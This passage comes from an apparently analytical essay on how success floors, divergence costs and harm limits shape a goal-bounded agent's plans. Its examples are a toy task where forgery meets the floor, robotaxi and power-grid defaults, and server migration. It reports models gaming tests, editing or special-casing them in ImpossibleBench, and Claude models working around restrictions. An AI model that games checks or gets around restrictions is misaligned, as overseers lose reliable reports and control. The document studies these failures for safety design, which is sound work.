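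Reliable audits would also let a designer apply the floor to true success instead of passing. In the example above, reaching 90 percent true success would require a policy ratio of at least 45 instead of 9, so a cap on the ratio would have to be five times as high.

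## How do the reference and the success floor change the plan chosen?

If an honest plan can meet the success floor, the secondary cost and its reference policy determine how often the agent cheats. In the signed-form task, a floor of 0.9 leads to forgery in nine out of ten runs under one cost and in fewer than one in 5,000 under another. If no honest plan can meet the floor, the choice of cost matters much less, because every policy that meets the floor involves cheating.

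### One task under five costs

The table assumes that reminders and forgery always work. The hypothetical clerks in the last row wait with probability 0.5, send reminders with probability 0.4999 and forge with probability 0.0001.

| Secondary cost | Wait | Send reminders | Forge | Lowest cost that meets the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.9 actions |
| Total variation from the base model | 0.10 | 0.09 to 0.89 | 0.01 to 0.81 | 0.80 |
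| KL from a uniform reference | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.15 nats |
| KL from the base model | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.76 nats |
| KL from the clerks' behaviour | 0.10 | 0.8998 | 0.00018 | 0.37 nats |

Counting actions gives the worst result, because forging takes one action and sending reminders takes three. Measuring the size of actions instead could reverse the choice. If the designer gave each reminder a size of 1 and the forgery a size of 2, the agent would still forge if it minimised total size (2 against 3), but it would send reminders if it minimised the sum of squared sizes (3 against 4).

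Total variation doesn't settle the choice, because every policy in the ranges shown moves the same amount of probability.

A uniform reference gives all three options the same probability. A designer with no data on normal behaviour might choose it, but the result depends on how the designer lists the options. If the list contained four ways to forge, each of the six options would have a reference probability of 1/6, and the agent would forge 72 percent of the time. With the base model or the clerks as the reference, splitting forgery into four options would change nothing, because the four would share forgery's original probability.

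In all three KL rows, the plan follows from one formula:

probability of forgery = p × (forgery's share of the reference policy's successes)

This share is 1/2 for the uniform reference, 1/10 for the base model and 1/5,000 for the clerks. The formula doesn't include the base success rate, so if the clerks succeeded in only 5 percent of tasks but still forged one success in 5,000, the agent would choose the same plan, though its divergence would be 2.38 nats instead of 0.37.

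The size of the divergence is therefore a poor guide to safety. Of the three KL rows, the one with the smallest divergence has the most forgery. Replacing all forgery with honest reminders would also increase the agent's divergence most under the uniform reference, by 0.62 nats, compared with 0.09 under the base model and 0.0002 under the clerks.

The clerks are the best reference in the table, but the result depends on their probability of forging, which is hard to measure. A record of 1,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of containing no forgery, so a clone trained on it would have to extrapolate. If the clone estimated the probability at 0.005, the agent would forge in 0.9 percent of runs, 50 times as often as with an accurate reference.

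The table has no row for penalties on changes to the state of the world, because the result depends on which features the designer compares. Both plans leave a signed form in the folder, but sending reminders also leaves three messages in the supplier's inbox. Such a penalty could therefore favour forgery unless the features included whether the supplier had really signed.

### Raising the floor

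When outcomes are certain, raising the success floor hardly changes the kind of plan chosen. Under a KL cost, the share of successes that come from forgery stays the same.

A KL cost also does little to discourage a demand for certain success. At a floor of 1, the divergence is only ln(1/b), which is 2.30 nats for the base model and 0.69 for the clerks. Raising the floor adds divergence at an increasing rate, which for the base model is 4.4 nats per unit of probability at a floor of 0.9 and 6.8 at 0.99. This rate grows without limit as the floor approaches 1, but so slowly that raising the floor from 0.99 to 1 adds only 0.08 nats.

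The floor matters much more when honest methods can fail. Suppose reminders work just 60 percent of the time, while forgery always works. An agent that never waits and forges with probability f succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − f) + f, so a floor of 0.9 requires f to be at least 0.75. In general, if the honest method works with probability r and the floor p is higher than that, the agent must forge with probability at least:

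(p − r)/(1 − r)

The next table shows the probability of forgery at four floors when reminders work 60 percent of the time.

| Floor | Lowest possible | KL from the clerks | KL from the base model | KL from a uniform reference | Number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
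| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

The choice of cost greatly changes the plan at a success floor of 0.5, but at 0.9 the three KL costs lead to almost the same plan. The agent that uses the clerks' behaviour as its reference forges 7,500 times as often as they do, with a divergence of 6.5 nats, because no policy that meets the floor is closer to that reference.

Raising that agent's floor from 0.60 to 0.75 increases its probability of forgery from under 1 percent to 37.5 percent. A designer should therefore find out how often honest methods work before setting the floor, because a good reference is far more useful when the floor is below that rate.

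These figures assume that the agent commits to one plan at the start. If it had time to send reminders and see whether they worked before deciding to forge, it would need to forge in only 30 percent of runs, though that is still three quarters of the runs in which the supplier doesn't reply.

### Why the cost cannot overrule the floor

A secondary cost only ranks the policies that meet the success floor. If all of them involve frequent forgery, the agent will forge frequently, however high the cost. Even if the clerks never forged, and all these policies therefore had an infinite cost, the agent would still need a separate instruction to stop.

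Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives a real parallel. In most of its cases, Claude models worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, and it switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools worked reliably. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. The report doesn't concern agents with a success floor and a secondary cost, so it is evidence only that capable agents may treat a restriction as an obstacle to get past.

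### A divergence cap with permission to fall short

One way to stop the agent from diverging as far as it takes to meet the floor is to cap its divergence and let it miss the floor when it can't satisfy both. With the 60 percent reminders, the best honest plan is to always send reminders, which has a divergence of 0.69 nats from the clerks' behaviour. A cap of 1 nat allows that plan but rules out a success rate of 0.9.

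The designer still has to decide what the agent does next. If the agent raised its chance of success as far as the cap allowed, it would forge in 6.4 percent of runs to increase that chance from 0.60 to 0.63. A cap of 2 on the policy ratio would work better, because the agent could send reminders in almost every run but forge in at most 0.02 percent.

The cap also depends on the reference. With the base model as the reference, the cap would have to be at least 2.41 nats to let the agent send reminders every time, and a policy within that cap could also forge 66 percent of the time. With the clerks as the reference, a policy within the cap needed to allow reminders every time could forge 11 percent of the time.

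When no policy satisfies both the floor and the cap, it seems safer for the agent to report the conflict, but only in that case. If a report always counted as success, an agent that minimised its number of actions could report on every task, since sending one message takes fewer actions than sending three reminders.

Some language models have cheated less when allowed to stop. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered programming tests to contradict the task description. They told models to follow the description, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of realistic software tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54 percent of the time and o3 49 percent. When the models could flag the task for a human and end the run, these rates fell to 9 and 12 percent. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The option lowered performance on ordinary, solvable tasks only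 slightly.

On a set of simpler tasks, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85 percent of the time when told to follow the description and leave the tests unchanged. When the prompt also told them to stop and explain if any tests were flawed, the rate fell to 1 percent for GPT-5 and 33 percent for o3. Allowing repeated attempts raised the average cheating rate across all models on the impossible software tasks from 33 to 38 percent, perhaps because models turned to cheating after honest attempts had failed.

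These models had no explicit success floor, but their tasks resembled having a floor that no honest plan can meet. The results suggest that permission to fall short can help a great deal, though the effect differed between models, so a designer can't rely on it.

### A separate limit on harm

The other fix is to cap the probability of harm directly, which the method of Dima and colleagues allows. A user can set several floors and caps at once, even for events that overlap or depend on one another, as long as some policy satisfies them all.

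When reminders always work, this protection adds little divergence. With a success floor of 0.9 and a cap of 0.01 on the probability of forgery, the agent that minimises KL divergence from the base model sends reminders with probability 0.89 and forges with probability 0.01. The cap raises its divergence from 1.76 to 1.82 nats. The agent uses the whole forgery allowance because that keeps it closer to the base model, so the designer should set the cap no higher than the risk they are willing to accept.

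With the 60 percent reminders, no policy satisfies both the success floor and the harm limit. The highest possible success rate with a forgery probability of 0.01 is 0.604. The method of Dima and colleagues begins by looking for expected totals that the agent can achieve and the user would accept, so a planner with an accurate model would find the conflict before acting. The success floor should then be lowered, because relaxing the harm limit would defeat its purpose.

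Unlike a divergence cap, a limit on harm doesn't depend on the quality of the reference policy, but it covers only the harms that someone has listed. Zhong and colleagues saw this problem when they made the test files read-only. This stopped models from editing the tests, which had been the main way Claude Opus 4.1 cheated, but models could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero but also worsened performance on ordinary tasks.

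A divergence cap can also restrict harms that nobody listed, such as wiping the contract archive, if they are rare enough under the reference policy. It restricts unusual but harmless plans just as much. Combining a strict cap on known harms with a looser cap on divergence seems sensible.

### Should the agent strictly minimise the cost?

Dima and colleagues advise against it, since minimising an imperfect safety measure is again optimising a flawed objective. Instead, they suggest giving each candidate action a score on several safety criteria, adding up the weighted scores and drawing an action at random with:

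probability proportional to exp(−k × total score)

A lower score is better. If k is 0, the agent is equally likely to choose any candidate, and as k grows it comes closer to always choosing the one with the lowest score.

Suppose 1,000 plans meet the floor, and one of them is harmful but has the lowest score because of an error in the measure. An agent that strictly minimises the score always chooses that plan. If the agent instead chooses at random, and k makes the harmful plan ten times as likely as each of the others, it chooses that plan only about 1 percent of the time.

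However, randomising also gives weight to plans that the measure correctly ranks as worse. Suppose instead that 900 of the 1,000 plans are harmful and the measure ranks them all below the 100 good ones. Strict minimisation never chooses a harmful plan, but an agent that makes each good plan ten times as likely as each harmful one chooses a harmful plan 47 percent of the time. Random choice is therefore safer when harmful plans are rare and the scores are unreliable, while strict minimisation is safer when harmful plans are common and the scores are accurate.

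The result of this kind of random choice depends on how many versions of each plan the designer lists, as it does with a uniform reference, because the method minimises the average score plus 1/k times the KL divergence from a uniform distribution. Multiplying each plan's weight by its probability under a better reference policy would fix this.

Under the criterion Dima and colleagues propose for deviation from a default policy, the agent's choice can depend heavily on k. In the signed-form task, where outcomes are certain, suppose deviation is the only criterion and the agent assumes equal probabilities for its candidates. An action's score is then −ln(reference probability) plus a constant, and the agent chooses between reminders and forgery in proportion to their reference probabilities raised to the power k. With the base model as the reference, forgery accounts for one success in ten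 when k = 1 and one in 82 when k = 2, and the agent never forges if it strictly minimises the score.

Strictness helps here only because the base model's most common way of succeeding is honest. If four of every five passes under the reference policy came from fooling the test, 80 percent of passes would be false with k = 1, 94 percent with k = 2 and 100 percent with strict minimisation.

Minimising the KL divergence of the whole policy, as in the first table, instead keeps forgery at one in ten successes, so an agent can minimise this cost strictly and still act at random.

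This also answers a standard objection to random behaviour, set out in *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*. If the value of a policy is the average value of its options, a random mixture can be best only if every option in it is equally good. An agent that sometimes takes worse options would gain by removing its randomness, and a capable enough agent might rewrite itself to do so. Safety methods that rely on random choice would then stop working as agents became more capable.

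But KL divergence is convex, so unlike an average of fixed values for each option, it can be lower for a mixture of two policies than the average of their separate divergences. A random policy can therefore be the best one. In the signed-form task, replacing all forgery with reminders would take the agent farther from the base model, so an agent minimising that divergence has no reason to remove the randomness.

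*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* proves more generally that an agent with a concave score has no incentive to replace that score with another, as long as it updates the score in a particular way as events unfold. The update depends on what the agent would have done if events had gone differently, which could make it hard to apply in practice.

The method of Dima and colleagues keeps the expected totals for success and harm within their limits, whichever candidates the agent draws at random. A designer can therefore put known harms into the limits, which the agent has to respect exactly, and use less reliable criteria to weight the random choice.

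## When is staying near the default itself unsafe?

Staying near a default is unsafe when the default itself causes harm. This can happen because the task needs constant control, the default was designed for other conditions, the reference policy includes harmful behavior, or stopping midway is worse than finishing or never starting.

A success floor gives only partial protection, because it puts no condition on how the agent may fail. With a KL cost and certain outcomes, the agent keeps the reference policy's mix of failures as well as its mix of successes:

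probability of a harmful failure = (1 − p) × (harmful share of the reference policy's failures)

With a floor of 0.9, the agent fails harmfully in 2.5 percent of runs if a quarter of the default's failures are harmful, and in 10 percent if all of them are.

### Tasks that need constant control

Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. Suppose an agent takes over a moving car and must reach an exit with a probability of at least 0.9, and its secondary cost is the number of steering corrections. The policy with the lowest cost steers all the way in 90 percent of runs and never touches the wheel in the other 10 percent. Raising the required probability to 0.999 would make these crashes rarer, but when the agent did fail, it would still fail by crashing.

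Penalties on changes to the world have a similar problem. Lindner and colleagues consider the stepwise baseline especially risky for an agent driving a car, because it compares each action with letting go of the wheel at that moment. If the measure penalises gains as well as losses, the agent receives a penalty for every crash it prevents. If it penalises only losses, neither steering safely nor driving into a wall is penalised, because the car would have crashed anyway if the agent had let go. Comparing with inaction from the start does not help if the car was already moving when the agent took over.

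On an electricity grid, doing nothing can be right most of the time and still be a bad default. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) describes a competition where an agent must keep a simulated grid supplied by switching connections, which is cheap, or changing how much power stations produce, which is costly. An agent that never acts is a standard point of comparison. According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it scores 0 under the competition's rules.

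*Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) compared how long different agents kept two small grids running, with and without an opponent attacking the grid. The do-nothing agent did worst in all four settings. In the easiest setting, every other agent achieved the best possible result.

Successful agents don't need to act often, though. The agent in *PowRL* (2022) used fewer actions than the other learned agents and survived 11 test scenarios, while the winner of an earlier competition survived 10. A cost on actions is therefore reasonable for a grid, as long as something makes the agent act when a line is close to overloading. A floor on avoiding a blackout does this only for blackouts before its deadline. If the floor covers the period up to midnight on Sunday, an agent that minimises its actions has no reason to relieve a line that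 will fail at 1 a.m. on Monday.

### A default made for other conditions

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The Cruise car braked but ran her over, stopping 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It might have continued for up to 100 feet if the software had not detected a slipping wheel.

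The car was carrying out a default meant to make it safer. Such a manoeuvre aims for what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the risk need not be minimal, despite the name. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape with another car, and the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move out of the way quickly.

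Stopping and waiting turned out to be the wrong default during a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

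A single car that stops when in doubt causes little trouble, but a fleet doing the same can bring a district to a standstill. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city and warned that hundreds of frozen cars could block rescuers after an earthquake or fire. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

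Similar problems continued in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display. Four days later, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, wrote to developers of driverless cars. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, which quotes the letter, describes a "clear pattern" of cars interfering with emergency workers, including by blocking ambulances and firefighters. In the letter, the regulator also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases, as The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* reports. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city on November 18 after cars that could not get through flooded streets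 caused traffic jams.

None of these companies has said that its cars minimise divergence from a default, so the cases are evidence about defaults but not about the secondary cost. They show that a single safe default is hard to find even for a narrow task that engineers have studied for years.

### Harmful habits in the reference

A reference policy can have harmful habits that don't affect whether it succeeds. Suppose that in the signed-form task, 30 percent of the base model's runs with reminders also send the supplier's bank details to the whole office. The leak doesn't affect the outcome, so the KL-minimal agent also leaks the details in 30 percent of its runs with reminders. But the agent sends reminders in nine times as many runs as the base model, so leaks rise from 2.7 to 24.3 percent of all runs. Avoiding every leak would increase the agent's divergence from 1.76 to 2.04 nats.

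The more common a habit is in the reference policy, the more a KL cost penalizes dropping it. If the reference takes an action with probability h, never taking it adds −ln(1 − h) nats at each opportunity, which is 0.01 nats when h is 1 percent and 1.6 nats when h is 80 percent.

The Cruise crash also involved such a habit. Before the collision, the pedestrian crossed the Cruise car's lane. The car accelerated for the entire 2.6 seconds she was in the lane, gaining about 8 miles per hour, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California's road rules, which require drivers to slow down for people in a crosswalk. The prediction was right, so the manoeuvre would look like a success in a driving log. If a reference policy learned from such logs accelerated at 80 percent of these crossings, an agent that slowed down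 at ten of them would add 16 nats of divergence.

Human demonstrations can pass on faults in the same way, which may be why the anchored cars in Cornelisse and colleagues' study left the road more often than the unanchored ones.

A low KL divergence also means that there is little statistical evidence of changed behaviour, so nearness can make a departure harder to notice.

### When stopping midway is the worst outcome

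Naiff and Goel observe that comparing an agent's plan with doing nothing from now on can lead to harm in any task where a sudden interruption is harmful. Their example is a self-driving car about to enter a bend. Many office tasks are also harmful to interrupt. Someone moving a company's files to a new server may have to switch off the old one first, and for a while neither works.

A goal-bounded agent may have a reason to stop after switching off an old server but before starting the new one. Suppose the secondary cost is the number of actions and the floor is 0.9. Switching off the old server takes one action. Starting the new one takes one more action in 90 percent of runs and 20 in the other 10 percent, and the agent finds out which only after the old server is off.

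| Policy | Average number of actions | Chance of success | Chance of ending with no server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always finish | 3.9 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Don't start in 10 percent of runs | 3.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Start every time, give up if it proves hard | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The agent chooses the last policy because giving up saves the most actions when the most work remains. That policy leaves the company without a server in one run out of ten, whereas an agent that had never started would have left the old server running.

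A cap on divergence can cause the same kind of failure. If an agent runs into unexpected difficulty and uses up its cap halfway through a task, it has to return to the reference policy, which may not be able to finish the task. It seems sensible to reserve part of the cap for reaching a state where the agent can stop safely.

*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reports that cars froze in the middle of rides during the power cut. Videos showed several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Ending the service safely required more driving. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to their depots in waves. Waiting can also make it impossible to finish later. According to ABC7 San Francisco, some of the cars stranded on July 4 ran out of power and needed towing.

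### What should a default be compared with?

To judge whether a default is safe, a designer needs something to compare it with. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose two reference values. The baseline value is how well things would go, by the designer's own preferences, if nobody deployed the agent. An agent that does worse than this is harmful. The orthogonal value is how well things would go if the state of the world had nothing to do with what people want, as if the benefits of past and future human work had disappeared. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if:

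V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

η is close to 0 for a robot that knocks over a vase, because this leaves it slightly below the baseline value, and close to 1 for an agent that wipes out everything people have built.

Marklund and colleagues reject several more familiar reference values. An agent that falls short of the best possible performance may still leave people better off. The worst possible performance is what a malicious agent would achieve, but the usual worry is an agent that does harm while pursuing something else. Random actions do almost nothing in some environments and cause disasters in others. A reference policy that the designer can choose freely doesn't mark the line between benefit and harm either, because an agent could do worse than a good reference and still be useful. By the same reasoning, an agent could match a bad reference and be harmful.

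Having no agent is different from having an agent that does nothing. If an agent driving a car on the highway does nothing, the car crashes, but without the agent, a person would be driving. Marklund and colleagues model this difference by giving the world separate dynamics for when the agent isn't deployed.

The paper's own example shows how much deploying an agent that does nothing can differ from not deploying one. A position on a grid represents the state of the world, and people have already moved it towards the place they want. If no agent is deployed, people keep improving the state, and the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the state already reached and 3.7 from further improvement. Once an agent is deployed, only its actions move the position, so an agent that always stays put gets 4.1. Since the orthogonal value is 0, this is catastrophic to degree 0.47, even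 though the agent has changed nothing.

The example is a toy, and computing these values for a real task would require knowing what people want and what they would have done without the agent. Marklund and colleagues offer the definition for theoretical analysis, not as something an agent can calculate. The definition still suggests that running a default should, at minimum, be no worse than having no agent at all. A thousand robotaxis standing still in a power cut fail that standard if traffic would have moved better without them.

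### Fallbacks designed by experts

A default could be a policy that experts know to be safe, rather than inaction. This requires people who understand the environment well enough to write such a policy, and an agent that can still reach safety from its current state. Lindner and colleagues warn that designing one takes a lot of time and isn't always feasible. They regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem that must be solved before anyone can use impact penalties there.

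Expert knowledge seems to help on the grid. In the tests reported by *PowRL*, the agent that survived the most scenarios (12) had started by imitating an expert controller. But it placed only third in the original competition, so the advantage may not be reliable.

A fallback is most likely to fail in situations its designers did not take seriously. Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have kept track of the pedestrian through the impact. Koopman argues that developers' sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

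### Defaults that depend on the situation

A default can also change with the circumstances. The grid agent in *Blackout Mitigation via Physics-guided RL* (2024) takes remedial action only when the most heavily loaded line reaches a threshold. This rule works well if a single measurement reliably shows when doing nothing has become dangerous.

Cruise's default already depended on the situation. After a collision, its cars would pull over in many cases and stay put in others, based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The rule might have been adequate, but the software misjudged the situation. Cruise updated the software to fix this and said the new version would have kept the car where it was.

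Designers can reduce this risk by requiring the agent to be more certain before it takes the action that would do more damage if it has misread the situation. If moving with a person trapped under the car is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should move only when the chance that someone is trapped is below about 0.1 percent. Koopman similarly recommends that a car locate everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it, before it moves.

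Road testing is unlikely to reveal the remaining errors. Cruise estimated that this fault could again cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ruling out a fault that rare with 95 percent confidence would take between 30 million and 300 million miles without an incident. For comparison, Waymo reported in December 2025 that it had driven more than 100 million fully autonomous miles in total.

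After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars more information about outages so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively. This change addresses only outages, while the stoppages of July and November 2026 began with crowds and floods.

### Handing control to a person

Another possible default is to let a person decide. In Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, which MIRI summarised in 2019, an agent can occasionally let an adviser choose its action. This allows it to learn in environments with traps, which are mistakes it could never recover from. Most earlier guarantees assumed either that there were no traps or that the agent could start again. In 2021 Kosoy proposed comparing the agent with one that always delegates, a standard that Marklund and colleagues consider closely related to their baseline value. Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator also relies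 on a person when its models make different predictions.

This default avoids the problem of defining a no-op, since a person at the wheel keeps steering. It also adapts to conditions the designer did not foresee. But it is only as safe as the person's decisions. If handing over carries no penalty and the person can meet the success floor alone, a goal-bounded agent will hand back every task. The designer has to penalize use of the person's time, but not so heavily that the agent stops asking.

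The person also has to be available in time. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman concludes that a brief wait for them would have been justified. A car travelling at 65 miles per hour on a highway covers nearly 480 feet in five seconds, so it needs another safe default while it waits.

Delegation can also fail when many agents need help at once. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and cars normally send five. If a power cut raises this to 30, the backlog grows by ten a minute, and a request sent an hour into the power cut waits half an hour for an answer. Axios reports that the real power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and a car without a connection can't send a request.

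Even a prompt answer from a remote operator may not be good. A letter from Senator Markey's office (March 2026) reports that companies' policies, standards and qualifications for remote operators vary widely. An operator who sees delayed video from a few cameras may also know less about the scene than a driver in the car would.

### Separate limits on harm

A limit on the probability of harm applies no matter how close the agent stays to its default, so it also covers the runs in which the agent fails. In the highway example, a limit of 0.001 on the probability of a crash would stop the agent from letting go of the wheel in a tenth of its runs. In the server example, a limit on the probability of ending with no server would make the agent either finish the hard cases or never begin.

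A limit on a specific harm works only if the designer lists the harm and the agent predicts it. Blocking an ambulance is easy to overlook when writing a specification for a taxi. California has since added penalties for companies whose cars block emergency workers for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). Even a limit that named the harm would probably not have stopped the Cruise car from dragging a person, because the software did not recognise that the person was under the car.

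A limit on each agent can also miss harm done by many agents together. Suppose a power cut happens on one day in 1,000 and makes every car in a fleet of 1,000 stop in the street. Each car has only a 0.001 chance of stopping on a given day, which might satisfy its limit. If the cars stopped independently, about one would stop each day, but a power cut stops all 1,000 at once. The designer would need a separate limit on how many cars may stop at the same time.

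### Testing a default before using it

A designer should first run the default alone, for as long as the agent will work, and compare the results with having no agent. Short tests can be misleading. If a power grid has a 98 percent chance of staying up each hour when nothing is done, and the hours are independent, it has only about a 3 percent chance of staying up for a whole week. The test should also record how the default fails, because the agent's permitted failures may be of the same kind.

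Next, the designer can interrupt successful runs at many points, switch to the default and see what happens. This would reveal the missing server and the car in the bend. The runs should come from the agent as well as from the reference policy, since the agent may reach situations where the default has never operated.

If the default depends on the situation, the designer should also test, for each pair of situations, what happens when the agent is in one and its software reports the other. In Cruise's case, one test would have been a person under the car while the software reported a side impact. The worst results show where the agent needs more certainty before it acts.

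Another test is to run many copies of the agent at once while the network is down and nobody answers requests for help, because a default that passes with one agent may fail with a thousand.

Developers should search records of the reference policy for harmful habits, including in runs that succeeded. Common habits matter most, because the agent will copy them and a KL cost will penalize it for dropping them. It is better to correct them in the reference policy before anchoring an agent to it. Rare habits are harder to find, but a limit on the policy ratio can at least keep them from becoming much more common.
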